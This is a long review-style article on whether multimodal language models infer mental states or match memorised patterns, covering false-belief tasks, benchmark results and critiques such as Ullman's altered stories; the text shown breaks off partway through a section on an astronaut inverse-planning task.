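# Intuitive psychology in multimodal language models: telling social inference from memorised text patterns

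## What intuitive psychology is and how models are tested for it

Intuitive psychology is the everyday ability, mostly used without noticing, to explain and predict what agents do from their goals, beliefs, perceptions and feelings. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The onlooker can see only her movements and has to infer the desire and the belief. Those inferences allow predictions that the movements alone do not. For example, if the phone rings on the table behind her, she will probably stop searching and turn round.

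Language models that accept images and video can describe such a scene and give a plausible account of what the woman wants. Researchers disagree about whether the models work this out roughly as the onlooker does or rely on memorised text, hints in the question or patterns learned from pictures. Much of the disagreement is about what the tests can show.

Theory of mind is the part of intuitive psychology that attributes mental states to others. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, but some distinguish them. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), a set of animated tests for infants and machines, treats inferring goals as one component of theory of mind and leaves out beliefs and perceptions. Attributing a belief requires both an attitude (she believes) and a content (that the phone is in the purse), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's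 *Folk Psychology as a Theory* counts both among the minimal requirements of mindreading. The content can be false, which is useful in testing for the ability.

### The Sally-Anne task

In a false-belief task, the test-taker must predict what a person will do when that person believes something the test-taker knows to be untrue. If the belief were true, predicting from the belief and predicting from the facts would give the same answer, so nobody could tell which the test-taker had used.

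The best-known version, from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), adapts an earlier puppet play. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who points to the box makes an egocentric error, which means acting on one's own view of a scene when the task calls for another person's.

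The experimenter also asked two control questions, where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning, to check that the children had seen and remembered what happened. Every child answered both correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children (average age about four and a half) and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both. With only two hiding places, a child might point to the wrong one just because they preferred it. The second trial added a third, the experimenter's pocket, and the children who failed pointed there, where the marble now was, so a preference for one position could not explain their answers.

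Baron-Cohen and colleagues distinguished their task from line-of-sight tasks, in which a child indicates what someone can see from another position. A child can solve those using spatial skill alone, without attributing a belief to anyone.

Children everywhere go from failing false-belief tasks to passing them, typically in the preschool years. They start to read goals much earlier. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that newborns already prefer to look at faces, eyes and the movements of living things. *Shifting goals* reports that by about six months, infants who watch a man reach across a crowded counter for a spoon attend, like adults, more to the relation between the man and the spoon than to the path or speed of his arm. Most of the evidence comes from looking time, since babies tend to look longer at what they did not expect. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants of five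 and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the reach to the left was more like the movement they had seen before. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) found similar surprise in 11-month-olds who watched plain shapes without eyes or limbs. The infants looked longer when a shape went for a new object and when it made a detour that no obstacle required. They showed no such effect in a test of whether a goal belongs to one particular agent, or in one where the agent could no longer reach its usual object.

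The evidence that infants understand beliefs is weaker. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor who had not seen a toy being moved searched in its new location than when she searched where she had left it. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the debate over whether something weaker than an understanding of belief could explain this result. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated another widely cited experiment with 160 two-year-olds and found no evidence that the children anticipated the agent's action at all. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) found that the eye movements of 703 adults differed depending on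 whether an agent knew something, but those of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted. It seems fairly safe to conclude that infants understand goals, but whether they understand beliefs is still an open question.

Researchers also dispute how infants infer goals, and the same question applies to machines. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) gives the example of an agent, A, who heads for a box while a second agent, B, gets in the way. An infant could judge B unkind by a simple cue, that whoever blocks a path is bad. But if the box holds something harmful and A does not know it, B is protecting A. If A does know and wants the thing anyway, B looks paternalistic. The cue needs one exception after another to handle such cases. The alternative is inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed actions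 sensible. In testing, a simple cue of this kind is called a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

### How a picture reaches a language model

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal language model, is a language model that also takes images or video as input. In the common design, software divides the image into small square patches, and a network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. An image of 336 by 336 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide, one of the settings in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), gives 576 patches. A smaller network, the projector, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on medical reports, calls the results "visual words". The language model takes these in one sequence with the words of the question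 and produces its answer piece by piece. It generates only text, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains. Adding vision need not change the language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), training alters only the projector and leaves both the encoder and a text-only language model unchanged.

The training data therefore include all the text the language model learned from before it was given images. Developers then add captioned images, from which the model learns to predict the next word of the caption, as in *Let ViT Speak* (2026), followed by questions and instructions about images with their answers. The recipe in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* uses 558,000 image-text pairs to train the projector and 665,000 instruction examples to train the projector and language model together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) also lists web-scale video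 and image-text collections. This material already contains much intuitive psychology, since someone who captions a photograph "woman looking for her phone" has inferred her goal and written it down.

### Five routes to one right answer

Suppose a test item has a three-panel picture. A woman puts a cup in the cupboard above the sink. She leaves the kitchen, and a man moves the cup to the cupboard by the door. She comes back and looks in the cupboard above the sink. The question is "Where does she think the cup is, above the sink or by the door?" The right answer is above the sink, and a model could reach it in at least five ways.

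A model could recall this item from its training data, because the item is a version of the Sally-Anne story that uses crockery, and textbooks and web pages have retold that story for forty years. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data is called contamination.

A model could also use the wording of the question as a cue. Test writers tend to ask what someone "thinks" when that person is mistaken, so a model scores well by naming the place where the cup is not.

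A model could also reach the answer through a language prior, which is an expectation based on the words alone, regardless of what the picture shows. Here the words could suggest the answer because cups tend to be kept near sinks.

People usually want what they look at, and a model that has learned this regularity can also get the answer from the direction of the woman's face. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) warns that faces, dialogue and setting in natural pictures all offer shortcuts of this sort, and uses moving triangles and a tabletop of blocks to minimise them. *Video-Only ToM* (2026), however, objects that the grid worlds and controlled 3D scenes in most multimodal tests lack the richness of real settings.

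Finally, the model could infer the answer from what she saw. She put the cup above the sink and was out of the room when it moved, so she still believes it is there, which is why she is looking there.

Different routes, such as social inference and recall of memorised text patterns, can produce the same answer, so a researcher cannot tell from the answer alone which one a model used. A high score on a thousand items of the same design does not solve this problem, because each route could produce the right answer every time. Changing the items until the routes lead to different answers can help distinguish them.

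| Route | Item as it stands | Picture withheld | Nobody moves the cup | She watches the move, then looks above the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the item | sink | sink | sink | sink |
| Hint in "think" | sink | a guess | door | sink |
| Language prior | sink | sink | sink | sink |
| Visual habit | sink | a guess | sink | sink |
| Inference from what she saw | sink | a guess | sink | door |
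| Right answer | sink | none available | sink | door |

A model's blind baseline is its score when the picture or video is withheld. This is the standard control for a language prior, but it does not separate a prior from recall, because a model can use either without the picture. To control for recall, researchers test the model on an item it cannot have seen, or search its training data or behaviour for traces of the original item. To control for the hint in the question, they keep the question and make the woman's belief true, or reword the question.

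Testing for visual habit requires a minimal pair, which is two test items that differ in one fact, such as whether an agent could see an event. The original item and the version in the last column make such a pair. The woman's gaze is the same in both, but in the second she knows where the cup went, so she must be looking for something else, perhaps a saucer. Of the five routes, only inference gives the right answer to both items. However, a model could also pass with a more elaborate rule, such as naming the object's old location whenever the person is missing from the panel where it moves. One pair therefore cannot establish inference, and researchers need many pairs that vary why someone does or does not know.

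Some researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on that activity to find out what information the activity contains.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these controls to current models. Its test has 522 questions about images and video clips, such as why a person stops running after a bus. Models answer in their own words because multiple-choice options could let them answer by elimination. People scored 93.1% overall and 89.1% on the social questions. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% overall and 46.1% on the social questions. Without the pictures, its scores fell to 6.6% and 4.8%, so a language prior can account for very little of its performance. Recall is harder to rule out because, although the questions were new, the pictures came from public collections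 and a model may have seen some of them in training.

Guo and colleagues sorted the models' failures by cause. On the theory-of-mind questions, models had overlooked a decisive visual cue in 39% of failures, mistaken a person, object or role in 22%, and misread an intention in 23%. A reader who saw only the score would attribute all of these failures to poor intuitive psychology. A control question such as "What is the man holding?" would identify at least some of the cases in which the model had not taken in the scene. The test counts an answer as right if it agrees with what the human annotators concluded, and nobody checked those conclusions with the people shown.

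### Three positions

Some researchers hold that models infer mental states, citing human-level scores on tests that psychologists designed for people. Others hold that models match patterns, because small changes to test items that would hardly trouble a person have led them to answer wrongly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the question must first be divided into behaviour matching, which means giving the same answers as people, and computation matching, which means reaching those answers by the same kind of process, since a model could match people's behaviour without matching their computation.

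## The case that models infer mental states

Psychologists conclude that a five-year-old can attribute beliefs if the child predicts that Sally will look for her marble in the basket where she left it, even though it has been moved, and then passes a few more tests. They don't inspect the child's reasoning. Researchers who hold that models infer mental states want to apply the same standard to machines. A model could get one answer right through recall or a hint in the wording. But suppose it handles false beliefs, sarcasm, tactless remarks and facial expressions about as well as people do, on questions nobody has asked before. If it were inferring nothing, it would need a different shortcut for each kind of question, so a single ability that covers them all is the simpler explanation.

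The strength of this argument depends on whether the questions are varied and new, whether the comparison with people is fair, and what counts as simple. A child who has heard a few hundred stories is unlikely to have learned a separate trick for every test. This is more plausible for a model trained on a large share of the public web, because that much text contains material for many tricks.

### Results on written stories

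The early evidence came from text-only stories and older models. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft rewrote the Sally-Anne story so that GPT-4 could not simply recite it. In their version, a woman puts a photo in a shared online folder, and a colleague moves it to another folder without telling her. GPT-4 correctly said she would look in the first folder. The group concluded from this and other conversations that GPT-4 had an advanced theory of mind.

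Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford University, ran a more systematic test in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, as Dolan (2025) reported in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*. To guard against hints in the wording, Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model also answered correctly on matching stories in which the character's belief was true.

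In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider range of psychological tests to two families of models and to 1,907 people. According to PsyPost, each model took each test in 15 separate sessions with no memory of the others, so that each session could count as a new participant. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at detecting a faux pas, where someone says something without knowing that it will hurt, and on that one test Meta's LLaMA2 did better than people.

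The follow-up to that odd result is the most useful part of the study because it shows how far a score can overstate or understate a model's ability. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's success proved illusory, possibly because it tended to say that people did not know things whatever the story. GPT-4 could draw the inference but failed because it was extremely cautious about committing to a conclusion.

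Results for emotions were similar. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

These results meet the demand for variety. They are weaker on novelty, because the standard tests and much discussion of them were on the web before the models were trained, and critics soon found that trivial changes to a story could make a model fail. The results also cover only text, and a written story usually states who left the room and what happened in the meantime, which an onlooker would have to work out from what is visible.

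### Photographs of eyes

In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) then tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model, on pictures. They used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which has 36 black-and-white magazine photographs cropped to show only the eye region. Each comes with four words, for example "concerned", "panicked", "friendly" and "serious", and the test-taker picks the one that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The test is hard enough that adults' scores differ. According to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, the normal range is 26 to 30 correct answers, and a score below 22 indicates significant impairment.

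The researchers showed the photographs both upright and upside down. An inverted photograph contains the same light and dark areas as an upright one, so if it is harder to read, the cause is how the viewer processes faces. People are known to find inverted faces harder to read. The sample was 51 adults, after the researchers excluded two people for using a phone or tablet, which they could have turned round. GPT-4o took the whole test 25 times in each orientation.

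GPT-4o did significantly better than the human participants on upright faces but significantly worse on inverted ones. Turning the photographs upside down lowered people's accuracy by about 15% and roughly halved their odds of a right answer, while it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 50% and divided its odds by nearly 12.

One explanation is that GPT-4o was trained on the test. Researchers have cited it more than 8,000 times, and its photographs and answer options may well have been in the training data, which would make the upright faces familiar but not the inverted ones. So the group repeated the experiment with a newer test, the Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which has 37 colour photographs of White and non-White people. It first appeared online in April 2024, and OpenAI says GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023. This time 400 people took part, and the group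 ran GPT-4o on the test 200 times in each orientation.

GPT-4o again scored higher than people on upright faces and lower on inverted ones. On the inverted faces, people still scored above chance, which is 25% with four options, but GPT-4o scored below it.

This is good evidence against recall, though perhaps not quite conclusive. More than 9,000 people took the new test during its validation, so the photographs must have existed somewhere before publication. But it is hard to see how a model would have learned the answers from that. Whatever GPT-4o did with upright eyes, it could also do with eyes that were new to it.

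GPT-4o was more accurate on White faces than on non-White faces, while human participants showed no significant difference. The study does not establish why. Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o struggles with inverted faces because few appear in its training data, and uneven representation of racial groups could plausibly explain the racial gap too. If so, the model's accuracy depends heavily on training with many faces of the relevant kind.

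### What the wrong answers reveal

Two test-takers can have the same score and go wrong in quite different ways, so the researchers also compared the errors on the newer test. They began with consistency. A test-taker who guesses at random will spread the wrong answers evenly, a third to each of the three wrong options. To measure how far the errors departed from this, they ranked the wrong options from most to least popular and fitted a curve to the shares:

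P(x) = e^(−λx) / (e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ) + e^(−3λ)), for x = 1, 2, 3

If λ is 0, each wrong option gets a third of the errors, and if λ is 1, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. GPT-4o's λ was higher than people's in both orientations, so it tended to make the same mistake each time.

People confused much the same expressions whether the faces were upright or inverted, as if inversion had only made the task harder. GPT-4o made different kinds of errors when the faces were inverted. When it misread an upright "threatening" face, it chose "angry", as people did, but when the face was inverted it kept choosing "scared", the mistake people were least likely to make.

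The last measure asks how much a wrong answer reveals about the face that prompted it. If a test-taker says "angry" by mistake only when the face is threatening, someone who sees the mistake can work back to the face. The researchers calculated the information that all the answers carried about the faces (I). They compared it with the information left after spreading the errors evenly (I_flat) and with the most that any arrangement of errors could carry (I_conc):

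information in errors = (I − I_flat) / (I_conc − I_flat)

A value of 0 means the errors carry no information, and 1 means they carry as much as possible. GPT-4o scored higher than people on both upright and inverted faces, and its own score was higher for upright faces. Strachan and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4o picks up information about mental states even when it answers wrongly.

A weakness of that reading is that it compares 200 runs of one model with 200 different people. A single test-taker who sat the same test 200 times, with the options in the same order, would probably repeat the same mistakes, while different people have different habits. To check whether differences in ability explained the result, the researchers drew groups of people whose scores had the same average and spread as GPT-4o's, and the gap remained. But those groups were still made up of different people.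 The change in the kind of error between upright and inverted faces is more convincing, because it compares GPT-4o with itself.

The new faces rule out simple recall, and the question contains few clues to the answer, but a test-taker can score high without working out what anyone believes, or what they want and why. The prompt was "What emotion do the eyes in the image show?", and captioned photographs include many examples of worried, amused and angry faces labelled with the right word. A model could learn to match the look of the eyes to a word without representing a person with a view of the world. In that respect the test resembles the line-of-sight tasks that Baron-Cohen and colleagues set aside.

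A defender can answer that people also learn to read expressions from examples, and nobody denies that they are reading minds. That is a fair point about feelings. Reading them from faces is part of intuitive psychology, and GPT-4o did it better than the people it was compared with, at least when the faces were upright. But the result does not support the larger claim about beliefs. The study's wording also seems to have moved towards a narrower claim. The preprint's abstract described GPT-4o as "interpreting mental states". When Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Computers in Human Behavior*, the abstract used the phrase "extracting mentalistic information" and no longer mentioned the racial gap.

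### Stories with pictures

A test of the larger claim needs characters who know different things and pictures that contain some of the facts. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a set of illustrated stories that psychologists use with children into such a test. Its 591 stories cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, perception, sarcasm and moral judgement. The model reads each story in stages and answers questions at each stage in its own words. The model gets credit for a story only if every answer is right.

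In one of them, a boy called Leo asks his mother for a red toy car, then changes his mind and calls out that he wants a robot. The shop is too noisy for her to hear him. The cars have sold out, so she buys a robot instead and tells him that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo opens the bag and is surprised. To explain why, the test-taker has to reason about a belief about a belief, because Leo thought his mother knew he wanted a robot and so took her to mean that the robots had sold out.

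For 399 of the stories, the text contains everything needed to answer the question. On these, Claude Opus 4.7 got 93% right without the pictures and 92% with them. GPT-5.4 scored 87% and 88%, and people scored 76% and 81%. The older GPT-4o was already close to the human scores, at 79% and 82%.

People did poorly on these stories, even though the stories were modelled on a children's test. The human baseline comes from eight unpaid volunteers who responded to 36 stories each. Chen and colleagues found that some of them overlooked details, read too much into the story or gave explanations too short to earn credit. One wrote that they were unsure whether Leo's mother had bought anything. These are lapses of attention and effort, so it would be odd to conclude that adults understand minds less well than Claude does. The figures show that current models make few such lapses on written stories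 and can follow most of these situations without choosing from a list of answers.

The other 192 stories cannot be solved without the picture, and all scores are lower on them. Opus 4.7 still scores higher than people overall (62.5% to 52%), but with so few volunteers a ten-point difference means little.

| Percentage of stories correct, picture needed | All | What a character can see | Intentions | Moral judgement, belief and knowledge | Sarcasm and other non-literal speech |
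|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.0 | 68.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.5 | 60.9 | 26.8 | 71.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.3 | 53.6 | 29.3 | 71.8 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 24.4 | 66.7 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 61.5 | 72.1 |

The models scored higher than people overall because of their results on moral judgement and non-literal speech. People did better than every model at judging what a character can see and what a character intends. The human sample is small in each category, but the models' own scores, which are based on the full set of stories, also drop steeply in these two.

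An item from the original children's booklet shows how models fail. A girl tells her father that she wants the big cookie. There are three cookies in the kitchen, but from where he stands he can see only the small one and the medium one, so he will pack the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, said that he would pack the largest. When told that he had packed the medium one and asked why, they suggested that the big one might be too large for a snack. That explanation is plausible, but it ignores what the father could see.

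The models also had trouble with Leo's story, which needs no picture. Opus 4.7 got 57% of stories of that type right without pictures and 29% with them (people got 25%). The usual mistake was to say that Leo thought his mother did not know he had changed his mind. This is an egocentric error, because the reader knows that she did not hear but Leo does not. Chen and colleagues conclude from failures like these that models do not yet have a consistent or robust theory of mind.

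The high scores also call for some caution, because one Gemini model wrote the stories and another graded the answers. The grading looks sound. Judges from three companies agreed on more than 96% of a large set of answers to the text-complete stories, and where they disagreed over an explanation, human reviewers sided with Gemini 82% of the time. Google's own entry also did not come first. The story writing is a bigger concern, because Gemini sometimes made a story too explicit and gave away part of the answer. Three people checked every story, but they may have missed some cases. On the 28 text-complete stories in the original, human-written booklet, Opus 4.7 scored 79% without pictures, compared with 93% on the generated ones. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the generated stories may be somewhat easier.

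### Recent models on social video

The newest results come from video of ordinary social life, which is less tidy than an illustrated story. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tests 17 models on 1,000 questions about 630 clips from video blogs, interviews and recordings of daily life. The models also receive the speech, as sound or as a transcript. The questions cover what a person feels and why, what help the person wants, and what an onlooker should say or do.

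Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash came first with 85.7%, averaged over eight kinds of question. Five people who answered a random sample of 300 questions averaged 84.8%. On questions about psychological states alone, Gemini scored 82.2% and the people 82.8%. Several other models were within a few points. Taken at face value, these results support the view that models infer mental states, because the questions were about real people in varied situations and the models answered about as well as people did.

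People kept a clear lead over the models on timing questions, which ask whether to speak up, keep listening or leave someone alone. They got 79% right, while the best models got 67%. The models also gave poor reasons for some of their correct timing answers. Each model had to explain its answer, and another model compared the explanation with a list of supporting cues for that question. An AI model had drafted the cues along with the questions, and five researchers with a background in psychology reviewed the finished questions. For the eight proprietary models, explanations had weak or contradicted support in 39% of correct timing answers, compared with 3% of other correct single-choice answers.

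The 3% matters as much as the 39%. When the models answered correctly, their explanations usually agreed with the listed cues, as expected if they had used those cues. But a model can also produce a good explanation for an answer it reached some other way. Models can also earn part of the score without the video, since two small open models got 64% and 57% from the questions and answer options alone.

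The larger problem for this position is that the test by Guo and colleagues described earlier, from the same month, gave a very different result. Five of the models in *PsycheMME* also took that test, and the best model overall scored only 46.1% on social questions.

| | Psychological states, Hu and colleagues | Social questions, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82% | 32% |
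| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 78% | 16% |

People do well on both tests, but the models match them on one and trail by 50 points or more on the other. Several differences between the tests could contribute. In *PsycheMME*, nearly nine in ten of the questions about psychological states are multiple choice, and the models can use what people say. Guo and colleagues removed the sound and required free answers that met every criterion on a list. They also discarded any question that a close enough look at the picture would settle, and kept only 15% of what their annotators wrote. The answer format probably matters a good deal. Within *PsycheMME*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 88% on multiple-choice questions and 67% on open ones, though these were different questions.

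Someone who thinks that models infer mental states can argue that the low scores reflect poor visual perception, and there is some evidence for this. When Guo and colleagues let models work as agents that could crop, enlarge and re-examine the material, Claude Opus 5 gained 18 points on the social questions. Across four combinations of model and software, the share of theory-of-mind questions answered correctly rose from 32% to 49%. A model that had no grasp of people's motives would gain little from a closer look at their faces and hands. But the two Claude models also wrote 12 to 14 times as much reasoning in this set-up, so better perception cannot explain the whole gain, and about half of the theory-of-mind answers were still wrong.

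## The case that models match patterns

Researchers who hold that models match patterns would expect the same model to do well on one social test and badly on another, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did. In their view, a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour, and it gives the answer that usually goes with the kind of story or scene it is shown. It therefore does well when a test resembles that writing, but tends to give the usual answer even when a small change to the test makes that answer wrong.

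If models are matching memorised patterns, a few failures can be more informative than a high average score. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, uses multiplication as an example. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is still about 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised a table, because a general method of multiplying would work for any numbers. The comparison is slightly off because 213 × 261 is harder than 3 × 7, whereas the altered social puzzles are supposed to be no harder than the originals. That would make failing them stronger evidence of memorisation, but much of the argument since has been about whether they really are as easy.

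The doubts also come from developmental psychology. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which Ullman wrote with Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, treats intuitive psychology as part of the mind's "start-up software", the abilities that are present early and guide later learning. Infants who already take people to have goals and beliefs can learn a lot from a few examples, because they have a rough causal model of why people act. A language model starts without one and has to learn from what people happened to write. This is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that it learns something different from what a child learns. Ullman believes that machines could in principle have any human mental ability, but he thinks combining language models with explicit models of how people reason about minds is more promising than waiting for intuitive psychology to emerge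 from more text.

He also recommends starting by presuming that a model lacks theory of mind. People see faces in clouds and attribute moods to the wind, so they are likely to credit a machine with theory of mind too readily when it writes fluently about what Sally thinks.

### Eight altered stories

Ullman responded to the first version of Michal Kosinski's study, in which the best model was GPT-3.5. Like Kosinski, he gave the model a story and an unfinished sentence, then read off the probability of each possible next word.

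In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before, which is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. Asked to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman then made the bag transparent plastic, added that its contents were visible, and removed the line saying that Sam could not see inside. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label should not affect what she believes. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

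GPT-3.5 also completed a second sentence, about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. It gave the correct answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58%, against 36% for "chocolate". Ullman had at first reported a wrong answer here too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the story that made "chocolate" more likely. The mistake is slightly embarrassing for the paper but arguably helps its case, since someone keeping track of what Sam can see would not change their answer because of an extra space.

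He made three more changes to the popcorn story and four to a version of the Sally-Anne story. In that version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer: what the character believes | Probability of the wrong answer: what she loves eating, or where he will look |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
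| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

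GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The last row is perhaps the most damaging. Mark put the cat in the box himself, and GPT-3.5 was 99% sure that he thought it was in the basket. Ullman suggests that repeated exposure to Sally-Anne stories may have taught the model to name the place where the object is not. (A line about neither man knowing what happened while they were away might also mislead a hasty reader.)

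Ullman tested only one model on eight hand-picked stories, which is narrow evidence, and he did not give the stories to people. He did not publish a larger, systematic set because he worried that developers would train models on it and that nobody could then tell what the models had learned.

### Stress tests on more stories and models

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's changes to 40 stories to make a larger set of 183 examples, then tested several generations of OpenAI's models on it. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from his owner.

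On the original moved-object stories, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5%. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, 0% when the object was on the containers instead of in them, and 68.8% when asked about the person who had moved the object. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7%, 71.4% and 93.8% on the same three changes. The newer model was better at the standard puzzle and worse at the altered ones, as one would expect if it had learned the standard puzzle's answer more firmly.

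The older model may have scored higher without understanding more. In these altered versions the right answer is the object's real location, and a model that had not yet learned the false-belief pattern might name that place by default. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored 83.3%, higher than its predecessors, when a trusted person had told the character about the move, and the right answer there is also the real location. The percentages also come from only 73 moved-object examples in all.

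A second comparison used stories without Ullman's changes. The character is mistaken in all of Kosinski's stories, while an older collection called ToMi also includes stories where the character knows the truth. Shapira and colleagues rewrote some ToMi stories in Kosinski's format and left out the harder questions about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories but 52% on the rewritten ToMi stories, and text-davinci-003 fell from 87% to 21%.

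Two explanations have been offered for the models' errors on altered stories. The first is that people seldom write down the obvious, so the training data contains few stories in which someone sees a bag of popcorn and correctly believes it is popcorn. The second is that the newer models were trained to be helpful, which may have led them to treat a label as important because the question mentioned it. This explanation is less damaging than it first appears, because a person taking a test also assumes that the examiner included the label for a reason.

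They concluded that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. It is doubtful whether people would meet such a strict standard.

### Whether the altered stories are as easy as they look

In a control study for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people and the GPT models Ullman-style alterations of false-belief stories. The models had solved the ordinary stories almost perfectly, even newly written ones, but again did badly on the alterations. The people also failed on half of the alterations. This doesn't show that they lacked theory of mind, since they may have read quickly and followed the familiar script, or not thought about what transparency implies. Either explanation could also apply to the models.

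People's failures on these stories don't rule out pattern matching in the models, since people and models can fail the same question for different reasons. But they do undermine the claim in Ullman's title that the alterations are "trivial", and therefore the argument that any reasoner with theory of mind would get the stories right.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the exact step where the models went wrong. They took 14 stories of the popcorn type, all with transparent containers, and added one piece of information at a time. In one story, Anna finds a see-through container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. They ran each version 20 times on the June 2023 release of GPT-4, with chance accuracy at 50%.

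| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the transparent container | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Telling GPT-4 in plainer words that the container was see-through did not help. It needed to be told that Anna recognised the contents. Telling it that she recognised the label helped very little, and this version is a good control because it is nearly identical in wording and length to the one about the contents.

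Pi and colleagues argue that pure pattern matching cannot explain this. The version that GPT-4 solved was no closer to the familiar puzzle than the versions it failed, so it must have used the added fact. That seems right, but once the model is told that Anna recognises the ice cream, it has little left to infer about her mind. Without that help, it failed to infer that someone who looks at a thing knows what it is, which is among the most basic parts of intuitive psychology. Pi and colleagues accept this, and place the model somewhere between pattern matching and a robust human-like ability.

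### Astronauts and boxes

All of that evidence comes from written stories. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, by Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, reports an early test with pictures. The researchers showed models the pictures from earlier experiments on people, covering intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology, three areas in which Lake and colleagues had found machines lacking. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025, but the models were older: GPT-4V from November 2023, Claude 3 Opus from February 2024, and three much smaller open models, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2. The researchers thought it extremely unlikely that any of the models had memorised the answers.

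The first psychology task has 47 pictures of an astronaut walking to a base on an alien planet. The ground comes in different colours, and each astronaut finds some more tiring to cross than others. The astronaut can collect or ignore care packages along the way. The model rates from 0 to 10 how exhausting each terrain is for this astronaut and how much the astronaut likes each package. The only evidence is the route, so the task is a small exercise in inverse planning. An astronaut who detours around a pink patch probably finds pink ground tiring, and one who struggles across it to fetch a white package must really want the package.

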